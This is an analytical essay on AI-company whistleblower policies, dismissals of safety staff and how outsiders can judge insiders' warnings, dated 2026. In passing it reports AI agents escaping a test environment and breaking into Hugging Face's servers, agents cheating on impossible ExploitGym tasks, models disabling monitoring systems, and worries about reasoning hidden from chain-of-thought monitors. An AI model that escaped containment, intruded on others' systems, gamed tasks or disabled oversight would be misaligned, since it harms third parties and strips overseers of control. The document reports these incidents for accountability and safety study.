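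Anthropic averaged 5.7 in 2026, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. Google scored higher than OpenAI without publishing a policy, because the Future of Life Institute accepts survey answers as evidence and a company can earn points for an internal rule that no outsider has read. Meta averaged only 2.2 in the scores that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published before Meta answered the survey, so some of its rise may reflect better information rather than better rules.

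Some scores conflict with the documents. OpenAI's score for anonymous two-way communication fell from 10 in 2025 to 0 in 2026, although its 2026 policy expressly offers it. OpenAI also got 10 in 2026 for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, although AIWI could find no separate process in the policy for misconduct by senior leaders. Differences of a few tenths between the leading companies' scores therefore mean very little.

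A company's survey answers can also overstate the protection in its policy. The institute asked whether companies explicitly protect staff who turn to outsiders, "e.g., regulators, accredited journalists, civil-society groups", when internal channels fail. OpenAI chose "Full", but its explanatory note mentions only government agencies, and its policy treats unauthorised leaks to the media as misconduct. The institute's score for OpenAI's protection of public disclosure fell from 10 in 2025 to 5 in 2026, and the lower score is easier to defend.

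### What a channel needs before staff must use it first

A company that hears of a concern first can easily correct a mistaken employee and quickly fix a real fault, but only if its reporting channel has certain features.

To correct a mistaken employee, the company needs to give an answer she has reason to believe. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 60% chance that her concern is sound. An independent and competent reviewer, who upholds 90% of sound concerns and 20% of mistaken ones, rejects it. By Bayes' rule, she should now be much less confident:

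P(sound | rejected) = (0.60 × 0.10) / (0.60 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.80) ≈ 16%

The rejection leaves the probability at 60% if the reviewer would have rejected any concern to protect the launch, or if the reviewer cannot interpret the evidence and rejects concerns at random. The channel therefore has to be independent of the managers concerned and include people with the technical skill to judge the claim. It is hard to find one person with both the independence and the skill when the only experts on a model are the people who built it. A company could solve this by letting the channel's staff consult an outside evaluator without asking management.

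The EU's three-month limit for answering a report may suit an inquiry into false invoices, but a developer can release a model well within that time, so the answer may come too late to prevent harm. When a concern is about a planned release, the company should either answer it before the launch or postpone the launch.

Staff also need the right to appeal to the board, because executives may already know of the danger and have decided to accept it. At OpenAI, Compliance may send a safety concern to a board committee, but the policy doesn't give employees the right to do so themselves.

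Staff need to be free to go to an outside authority at any stage, which also gives managers a reason to answer staff concerns properly. The company should tell staff which authorities they can approach and confirm that no contract prevents it.

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 scores give a rough idea of how companies compare on these features.

| Feature, scored from 0 to 10 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
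|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial person or department to receive reports | 5 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Independent investigators with technical skill and resources | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Acknowledgement within seven days | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feedback within three months | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Right of appeal | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear information on outside reporting | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 3 |

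OpenAI's scores of ten for deadlines are too high for safety concerns, which have no deadlines. Even so, the companies do best at telling staff about outside authorities and worst at offering an appeal. None of the five companies appears to have every feature, so none could fairly require staff to report internally before going to a regulator. They can still reasonably encourage staff to speak to colleagues first.

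### The companies' case and the advice to stay away

OpenAI's policy encourages staff to raise safety concerns in the ordinary course of research, product development and launches, where others can respond early. It gives the sensible reason that judging a concern takes a great deal of context. In a statement published with the policy, OpenAI (2026) also said that confidentiality agreements still forbid staff to reveal trade secrets, except in protected disclosures, because the technology is important to national security. Transformer notes that executives worry their companies will become unmanageable if staff can release secrets under the guise of whistleblowing.

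The National Whistleblower Center, an American nonprofit, generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially those run by a company's legal department. Its reason, which AIWI quotes, is that company lawyers must act in the company's interest and are not obliged to pass a complaint to the government. Stephen Kohn, who leads the centre, has counted retaliation cases, but his count does not settle whether internal reporting is the riskier choice.

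The centre is right about lawyers, and OpenAI's revision only partly answers the objection, since its legal staff still handle some reports. But avoiding internal channels goes too far as general advice to AI staff. A colleague can often explain a strange log in five minutes, and a regulator who received every strange log would soon stop reading them. In New York, employees who followed the advice could lose their legal protection, because section 740 has a rule that they report internally first.

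The companies' arguments also have limits. The need for context is a reason to consult colleagues, but not to stay silent if they

 respond poorly. The need for secrecy is a good reason not to go to a newspaper, but a weak reason not to report confidentially to an official. A company that sets no deadline for handling safety concerns cannot claim that its reporting channel is fast.

AIWI's own, more useful advice is to consult an independent lawyer before escalating a high-stakes concern, even inside the company. An engineer who finds a bug in an evaluation can mention it in the next meeting, but if she thinks executives hid the evaluation's results, she should see a lawyer first.

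### Policies in practice

An employee's contract can undermine a good reporting policy without outsiders noticing. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave Google 9 out of 10 for making clear that non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing, and 10 out of 10 for protecting responsible disclosure to the media. Three months later Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, resigned over the company's military work and told the BBC that she was "not allowed to criticise Google for the duration of my life".

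IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also resigned, then posted the clause from an agreement he signed in 2024. He wrote that it contained no exemption for protected disclosures, and that he had formally raised the matter in September without result. After that, some current British staff found the same clause in their contracts. On 30 October an executive told staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who left. Google also removed the lifelong restriction for new hires but did not amend existing contracts.

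British law does not let such terms block protected disclosures, and one employee doubted that Google could enforce the clause against them, but still feared that it would silence colleagues. Google replied that staff could raise concerns with senior leaders through dedicated internal channels. Those channels do not help someone who has left the company or wants to warn the public.

Meta's record raises a similar doubt. The company invoked a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director at Facebook, and an emergency arbitration ruling barred her from promoting her memoir. She faces fines of $50,000 per breach. The Future of Life Institute considers Meta's policy scores reasonable but thinks this kind of enforcement undermines them.

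Companies would reveal more about how they apply their policies if they published figures on outcomes, such as the share of whistleblowers who left the company after reporting, as AIWI suggests. In 2026 all the companies in the institute's index scored zero both for measuring effectiveness in this way and for independent certification of their systems. According to AIWI, Anthropic has at least informally given the evaluator METR some information on the use of its channel, as part of a review of the RSP. Other developers could do the same, and an evaluator with access to the case files could check the figures without publishing anyone's name.

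## What happened to AI staff who spoke out, 2024 to 2026

AI companies publish almost nothing about what happens to staff who raise concerns, so outsiders have to rely on the cases that became public. Most of these come from OpenAI.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024. He had lost confidence that it would act responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he gave up equity so that he could criticise the company later. At that point he wanted to be free to express an opinion, not to publish a secret.

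Kokotajlo was one of eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left OpenAI. Another was Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on how to control future, much more capable systems. Leike gave his opinion that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said that his team had struggled to get computing power, although the company had promised the team 20% of its total. Someone with access to OpenAI's records could check that claim.

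In May 2024 the news site Vox obtained and published OpenAI's exit agreements, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following whistleblower disclosure, senators demand answers from OpenAI*. It is hard to find a good argument against that leak, because the text of a severance contract doesn't help attackers or rivals, and the contracts were keeping other people quiet about risks. OpenAI then promised to drop the terms.

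In July, whistleblowers told the SEC that they had filed a complaint alleging that OpenAI's severance, nondisclosure and employee agreements were illegally restrictive. The SEC was a sensible recipient because the complaint concerned the agency's own rules, and its lawyers could assess the agreements without knowing about AI. It would have been a much worse choice for a warning about how a model behaves. The SEC's response does not appear to be public.

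Congress reacted more visibly. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), a reprint from the Washington Post, describes a letter in which Senator Chuck Grassley cited the agreements and a report that OpenAI had rushed safety tests of GPT-4 Omni to meet a May launch date, despite employees' concerns. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" but that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In the *Letter to OpenAI* from Senator Brian Schatz's office, other senators noted that OpenAI's code for suppliers required them to run whistleblower channels and forbid retaliation, and asked whether OpenAI followed the same practices. OpenAI published its first reporting policy that October. The pressure probably helped, though the company may already have been working on one.

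### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, between the Vox story and the SEC complaint, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* carries the full text. The signatories asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested pay
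- to give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise
- to support open criticism and let staff raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

In the last commitment, the signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should use it before going public. Until then, they wanted staff to remain free to tell the public.

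This gives companies that want to hear of problems first a good incentive to build a process that staff can use. But the condition is loose, because the signatories set no minimum level of danger, though they did say that staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily. An engineer whose employer had no such process could claim a right to publish secrets about a minor fault, even if a regulator would have listened in confidence.

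OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). These met only part of the request, because the signatories also wanted to be able to raise concerns with regulators and independent experts.

*What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, from the technology newsletter Platformer, criticizes the letter on different grounds, for accusing the company of recklessness but offering few details. This is a fair criticism of the letter as a warning about danger. But the letter also asked for a channel for raising concerns, and that request needed less evidence. The signatories had to show only that staff could not speak freely, which the exit agreements had just shown.

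Former OpenAI staff, including Kokotajlo, later took a dispute about the company's structure to the authorities. They argued that its plan to escape its nonprofit parent's control would betray its mission. Fortune reported that the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed a court motion on behalf of former employees. Their case rested mostly on OpenAI's public plans and promises, so they could make it without breaching confidentiality.

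### The Hugging Face incident and the warnings before it

In February 2026 at least four senior figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI left publicly within about a week, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, posted a two-page resignation letter. An OpenAI researcher explained in a New York Times essay that she had left because advertising in ChatGPT could manipulate users. Another wave of resignations came in the autumn, after an accident had given people outside the industry a concrete reason to listen.

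In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a testing environment. They had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information they needed for a task (Associated Press, 2026). OpenAI let the evaluator METR investigate, and METR published its findings on 26 August.

The two OpenAI employees had warned executives internally about poor monitoring months earlier, but the executives had put the release schedule first. Later evidence supports their warning. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that OpenAI ran its new monitors on a replay of the incident and that they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. The replay was an easier test than a live one because OpenAI already knew what had happened, but it suggests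 that better monitoring could have given the company more than a day to act.

When OpenAI replied on 31 August to members of Congress who had asked about the incident, it did not mention the employees' warning. The lawmakers learned of the warning from the New York Times. If the emails had not reached a newspaper, Congress might not have known to ask about them.

### Opinions and confidential facts in 2026

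After the incident, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to help slow AI development so that safety work could catch up. Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, put the total at 1,386 including herself, which she guessed was 8% to 10% of all staff at frontier developers. The signatories argued that society may need the option to buy time, and that competition makes it hard for any one company to slow down alone. They included Anthropic's co-founders Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*. The letter disclosed no secrets, and an employee takes a much smaller risk by signing a letter that the chief scientist has also signed. So although it shows that many staff held this opinion, it is little help in judging what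 happens to staff who disagree with their leaders.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* says he did this at OpenAI from 2023 until July 2026 and then at Anthropic, so he had been at Anthropic for only about two months. He wrote on X that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

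His claims were narrower than many of the headlines suggested. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that he called both companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, not fake. He thought Anthropic's efforts were sincere, but that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

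Almost all of this is opinion. The closest he came to disclosing an inside fact was saying that colleagues believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade and called the present stage "crunchtime" and "endgame". That is evidence about expert opinion and contains nothing a rival could copy.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly confirmed it the next day. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, though he considered current models a relatively low risk. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, the problem of making much smarter systems do what people intend. That statement describes the company's own work and comes from the person in charge of it, so it is closer to a disclosure than most of what Coxon wrote. Hubinger and his colleague Samuel Marks, who also supported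 Coxon, were still employed at Anthropic when they spoke, so resigning was evidently not the only way to express this opinion there.

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026), an Associated Press reprint. Senators as far apart politically as Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders responded within a day or so. The New York City Council invited him to a hearing on 5 October, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Coxon was not the only cause of the reaction, as Amodei had already supported pacing in July. Coxon also said that METR's report on Hugging Face had shaken him, so an outside investigation had helped persuade an insider at a rival company to speak.

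David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in the autumn and published an essay in the Atlantic. He had helped to draft the company's Preparedness Framework, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, so he was criticising partly his own work. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and airports, with several layers of protection against human error.

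The blogger thezvi quotes Robinson's factual claim that in three and a half years, as far as he knew, he never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. OpenAI could rebut this by naming such people, and the claim reveals nothing useful to competitors. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of the critique "substantial and correct". Robinson's argument does not depend on a belief in human extinction, since he is more concerned about ordinary accidents. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes OpenAI's reply that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

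The anonymous staff who spoke to Axios in November went further than Coxon or Robinson by describing how unreleased models behaved in internal tests. Their report that the models were hard to contain is useful even to readers who reject their opinion that training should stop. Axios had more than two dozen sources, so one person's grudge is unlikely to explain the story, but the number would be weaker evidence if many of them had heard about the same few tests from the same colleagues. It is not public whether they had first raised the matter with managers, the board or a regulator.

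### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni on 1 October 2026, the date given in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The most detailed account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper on a model's "chain of thought", the notes it writes while working through a problem. Wang was a co-author. People can read these notes for signs of misbehavior, and OpenAI's researchers used them to investigate the Hugging Face incident. The three worried that models with new designs would do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

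They raised this inside the company first. In the summer of 2026, Balesni posted a proposal on the subject in an internal Slack channel whose members included Pachocki. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, had written the proposal. By August, Balesni and colleagues had written a similar one, and he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says he then shared a version without company secrets with Greenblatt, after OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

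Korbak's contacts, by contrast, came about because OpenAI made him its main technical contact for METR's investigation, and METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak had argued internally that METR would not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from OpenAI's intellectual property. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

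On 1 September the news site The Information reported that a new technique had made OpenAI's Astra model more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". OpenAI began a leak investigation, and security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later, managers called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

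The researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees on 8 October, and the company responded the next day.

| Matter | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once | The stated reasons were a pretext, and their safety work was the real cause |
| Contacts with outside experts | The misconduct went beyond their work with an evaluation group | They kept within their mandate and coordinated with board members and top executives |
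| Signal | Its use was not approved, but was not the only reason | Disappearing messages are a basic security practice in Silicon Valley |
| An executive's email | Wang's access was not itself a problem | Managers gave Wang repeated access as the reason; she opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it |
| Leak to The Information | Investigators suspected that the three had given design secrets to Greenblatt | They were not the source and shared no confidential information with outsiders |

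Greenblatt also denies leaking to The Information, and METR has since hired him.

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or which written rule they broke. In its statement, printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company mentions a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" but does not describe it. It later referred to a "pattern of misconduct", again without details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. The explanation is weakest in Wang's case, because the public has no specific reason for her dismissal if her access to the executive's inbox was not the problem.

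OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. That is a reasonable policy towards the public, because a full explanation might repeat confidential information or embarrass the people it dismissed. It does not explain why the company would not tell the researchers themselves. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that managers gave him no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni publicly invited the company to write to the researchers directly. A confidential letter listing the alleged breaches would have let the three answer the charges without revealing anything to outsiders.

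### Was it a pretext?

People who suspect a pretext point to earlier cases. In April 2024 OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and he believed he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed a safety executive who had opposed the planned release of erotica on ChatGPT. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, and that she called the allegation "absolutely false".

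These cases justify some suspicion, but less than they seem to. Raising concerns is part of a safety researcher's job, so almost anyone dismissed from a safety team will have raised some recently. Suppose 90 of the 100 people on a team raised concerns in the past year, and the company dismisses three team members for reasons unrelated to safety. The chance that all three had raised concerns would still be about 73%.

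OpenAI had also tolerated Korbak's criticism before. He had written publicly that he was "quite unhappy" with much of what the company did, and that he was glad to be allowed to say so. The company had chosen him to work with METR after that investigation became sensitive. It also said it strongly agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter. This is weak evidence of its motives, because, as thezvi observes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI would have expressed support whether or not it meant to follow them.

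In a letter dated 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They requested answers by 13 November, but none appear to be public. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face incident and others, alleging an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety. A court could order OpenAI to produce records that the House members could only request, although the lawsuit may not concern the dismissals.

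Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the available evidence whether it punished the three for their views, overreacted to a leak, or had a good reason that it has kept private. Balesni himself said part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation" by tired and paranoid people. Criticism of OpenAI's procedure is better supported. The researchers say they lost their jobs without a written charge, and OpenAI has not publicly rebutted this.

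### Belief, recipient and public interest in the October case

The researchers had good reason to be concerned about model design. OpenAI's own research leaders agreed that keeping models monitorable requires an industry-wide commitment, and Pachocki publicly worried about a race to build models that nobody can monitor. OpenAI also disclosed two cases in which its models had disabled monitoring systems while carrying out tasks.

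It is harder to judge whether they reasonably believed they were allowed to talk to Greenblatt in this way. He was a researcher at another organisation, had written a policy proposal and was a contractor on METR's investigation. Permission to discuss the proposal or the Hugging Face logs would not have covered Astra's design. In a long private chat, two experts could easily change subject without noticing. If that happened, it would be an honest mistake, and OpenAI says it is "extremely forgiving" of honest mistakes.

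If their account is right, they were cautious about whom they told. Balesni went to colleagues, a board member and an executive before speaking, with permission, to one outside expert. OpenAI had appointed Korbak to talk to METR. This is close to what an internal-first rule requires, and a much narrower disclosure than a leak to a reporter.

Using Signal can be a mistake even when staff are speaking to the right person. Disappearing messages protect a conversation from thieves and from an employer's investigators, but they also destroy the best evidence that the conversation was innocent. Employees who talk to an evaluator would do better to use a channel that keeps a record the company can't read at will. The evaluator could keep that record itself.

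Whether the public interest justified any breach of confidentiality depends on what the three shared. A proposal without company secrets does the company very little harm, and the subject matters to everyone who relies on these models. Sharing details of Astra's design would be harder to justify, because they could help competitors copy the technique and so speed up the race that worried the researchers. The public interest would justify telling an official that a new design hides more of a model's reasoning, but would seldom require explaining how to build one.

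The House Democrats called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers", but the term fits their outside contacts poorly if their own account is right. They say they broke no confidence and that the company had approved these conversations, which would mean they were doing assigned work. Their objections inside the company, such as Korbak's complaint that METR would get too little access, were ordinary internal reports. The dispute is partly about whether an employee can safely help an outside investigation while criticising the company's limits on it.

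### Why an invited evaluator is neither internal nor external

METR's staff did not work for OpenAI, so what Korbak told them left the company. But OpenAI had invited METR, decided what it could see, and redacted some of the findings it could share. Unlike a regulator, METR could not demand a document or protect Korbak's job. An employee who talks to an invited evaluator therefore takes some of the risk of going outside the company without the legal protection that usually comes with telling an authority.

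Whether staff may share information with outsiders also depends on the subject and on who is asking. Korbak could treat METR as part of an authorised internal inquiry when he explained the Hugging Face logs. Had he described an unrelated model design to the same person at METR, OpenAI could have treated it as a leak. In their letter, the researchers asked the company to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

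Anthropic's agreement with METR shows how a company can reduce staff's guesswork about what they may share. In October Anthropic said that METR staff would get "employee-like access", and that its own employees should share information with them except in listed categories. One of these is model architectures, which the company considers especially likely to leak. An engineer worried about a dangerous design may dislike that exception, but she would know before talking to METR that she needed to report the design to someone else, such as the attorney general.

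OpenAI has since given outside evaluators some access to its staff, but with limits. On 12 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators access like that of employees. On 16 November the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR story, reports that evaluators can talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI says they can ask to speak to more employees and it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

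These rules make an assessor a poor choice for an employee who wants to report a concern but fears retaliation. If an engineer who is not on the approved list told an Apollo researcher that someone had removed results from a safety report, the researcher would have to alert OpenAI before discussing it properly, and the company could learn who had spoken. An anonymous hotline, though flawed, might protect the engineer better.

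Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule keeps rumours out of the published report, but it could also leave out true information that only OpenAI can confirm.

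The disagreement about access became public in early December. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI was not giving its evaluators the access it had promised. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the company's plans and that talks were still under way. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither side had publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused. Even so, Meinke could criticise the company openly, which Korbak's former colleagues might no longer dare to do. Employees who lose access usually lose their salary too, while an evaluator still has its other work.

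### What the public cases leave out

Reporters and campaigners can collect only cases in which somebody spoke publicly or a document came out. They know that Kokotajlo gave up equity because he refused to sign an agreement to stay silent. Former employees who signed it and kept their shares had good reason to say nothing, and their silence is the agreements' worst effect and the one least likely to appear in a list of cases.

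The many cases from OpenAI may mean that it treats staff worse than its rivals do, but it is also the best-known developer, and journalists have watched it closely since 2024. Staff may also criticise a company more if they believe they can. Google DeepMind's lifelong non-disparagement clause could have kept its former staff out of the news, as OpenAI's agreements once did. To compare the companies, a researcher would need to know how many people at each raised concerns, and how many of them later lost their jobs or left.

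The cases are also poor evidence of which kind of disclosure works best. Coxon's warning spread within hours and helped change what politicians were willing to say, but it came two weeks after a major investigation into a real accident. Sharma's letter in February followed no such event. Because the two resignations differed in both timing and wording, nobody can separate the warning's effect from the accident's.

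A drop in cases would be just as hard to interpret. Korbak said after his dismissal that former colleagues were afraid to raise concerns and to talk to third parties, and Wang worried that they would not tell auditors what was really happening. If Korbak and Wang are right, OpenAI staff could give fewer public warnings in 2027 than in 2026 without the company having become any safer.

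## How outsiders can judge a technical warning

An official or reporter who hears a warning from inside an AI company usually has to decide how far to believe it without rerunning the test behind it. Even an accurate account of a test can mislead, because a model's behaviour depends heavily on the conditions. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were working on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which a model must break into a program through one specified flaw. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. Most of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had impossible tasks. OpenAI had also turned off the filters that normally catch hacking by its public model. An outsider therefore can't judge from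 the attack alone how often a customer's agent would do something similar.

A small test can also miss a real danger. A model that gives dangerous help in 2% of attempts would pass all forty runs of a test about 45% of the time (0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45). So a company could accurately report forty passes, and an employee could still be right that the model is dangerous.

Experts who have seen the confidential evidence can still disagree about how much it proves. METR (2026) had access to non-public material when it reviewed the section on the risks of automated AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and it found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to the sample size and framing of a staff survey. An outsider with the same documents would have needed some training in survey methods to take a side.

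Sometimes the best proof is unfit to publish. A prompt that gets a model to explain how to grow a pathogen would prove the danger, but publishing it would let any reader use it. Other proof is commercially sensitive. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others.

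### From a public image generator to an unreleased model

Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, gave a warning that outsiders could test. In March 2024 he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, about Copilot Designer, the company's image generator. He said it produced violent and sexualised pictures in response to innocent prompts. Anyone could use the product, so journalists at the television network CNBC tried it and got similar pictures. Microsoft then blocked several of the prompts.

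Reproducing such a result still takes some care, because an image generator produces a different image each time. If a prompt produces a violent picture once in twenty attempts, a journalist who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The journalist would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violent picture. A fix can also remove the evidence. Unless Jones had recorded the date and version, someone who tried the blocked prompts a week after Microsoft's fix might have concluded that he had made up his findings.

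In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, published conversations with the company's chatbot LaMDA and claimed that it was sentient, meaning that it could feel. Outsiders could read the conversations, but these did little to settle the question. Google said its reviewers had found that the evidence did not support him, and later dismissed him for breaking its confidentiality rules. Most outside experts also rejected the claim, since a program that has learned from human writing will talk about feelings whether or not it has any. The philosopher David Chalmers thought that such systems were probably not conscious but did not rule it out.

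More transcripts would not have settled whether LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine had asked it leading questions, including one that assumed it wanted people to know it was sentient. The science writer Janelle Shane then interviewed a different language model as if it were a squirrel, and it answered fluently about life as a squirrel. A transcript is not evidence either way if a sentient chatbot and an unfeeling one would both produce it. Warnings about deceptive models can have the same flaw. A false statement in a log may be an attempt to mislead or an ordinary error, so an employee who wants to show deception needs a test that would give different results in the two cases.

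The staff who told Axios in November 2026 that unreleased models were hard to contain did not give the public a product to try or a transcript to read. "Hard to contain" could describe one escape in a thousand runs of a test designed to provoke escapes, or repeated escapes during ordinary work. Only someone with access can find out which it was. Developers sometimes grant access even when no accident has prompted them to. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models. But outsiders can also lose access when they need it most. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* traces the attack mainly to an internal prototype that the company had never meant to release. OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted that prototype, and METR could not question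 it.

### Judging the expert instead of the evidence

People who cannot check a claim have to judge the person making it. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) proposed five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to decide which of two rival experts to believe: the arguments each expert gives, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals of each expert's competence, each expert's interests and biases, and their track records. All five are harder to use for judging AI insiders than for judging two doctors, for example.

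Laypeople often cannot follow an expert's argument, but Goldman thought they could notice which of two experts answers the other's objections. This works badly when secrecy keeps one of them quiet. An employee who will not answer a question may be protecting a trade secret, and OpenAI may have had a legitimate reason to say so little about the October dismissals. The content of a reply is more useful than its confidence. If an employee says that six failed runs are missing from a report, outsiders have something to check if the company blames a server crash, but not if it replies that safety is its highest priority.

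Agreement among experts adds evidence only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru tells them. Even a thousand such followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own word. AI staff don't defer to one another like that, but they have similar training, look at the same internal results and talk to one another often. Twenty colleagues who share a worry may have only two or three independent reasons for it. A researcher at another company who found the same problem in a different model would add more evidence than a twentieth colleague who agreed.

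Nobody licenses people to judge whether a model is dangerous, and the same companies employ both those who raise alarms and those who dismiss them, so it is more useful to ask whether a person's expertise covers the claim. A security engineer is qualified to say whether a model got out of its test environment, but has no special authority on whether society should stop building such models. Lemoine's job included testing LaMDA for biased language, but that did not make him an expert on consciousness.

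Financial interests are unusually hard to interpret in this industry. Staff with shares have a reason to keep quiet, so someone who gives up shares to speak, as Daniel Kokotajlo did, is probably sincere but may still be wrong. A warning that a model is dangerously capable may also persuade investors that it is valuable. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish publicly agreed with many of METR's conclusions about how fast the company's models were improving. An admission by the company under scrutiny is normally strong evidence, but this one came while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, when a reputation for rapid progress may have helped it. Goldman also warned that when a whole field shares a bias, its members' agreement is hard to evaluate.

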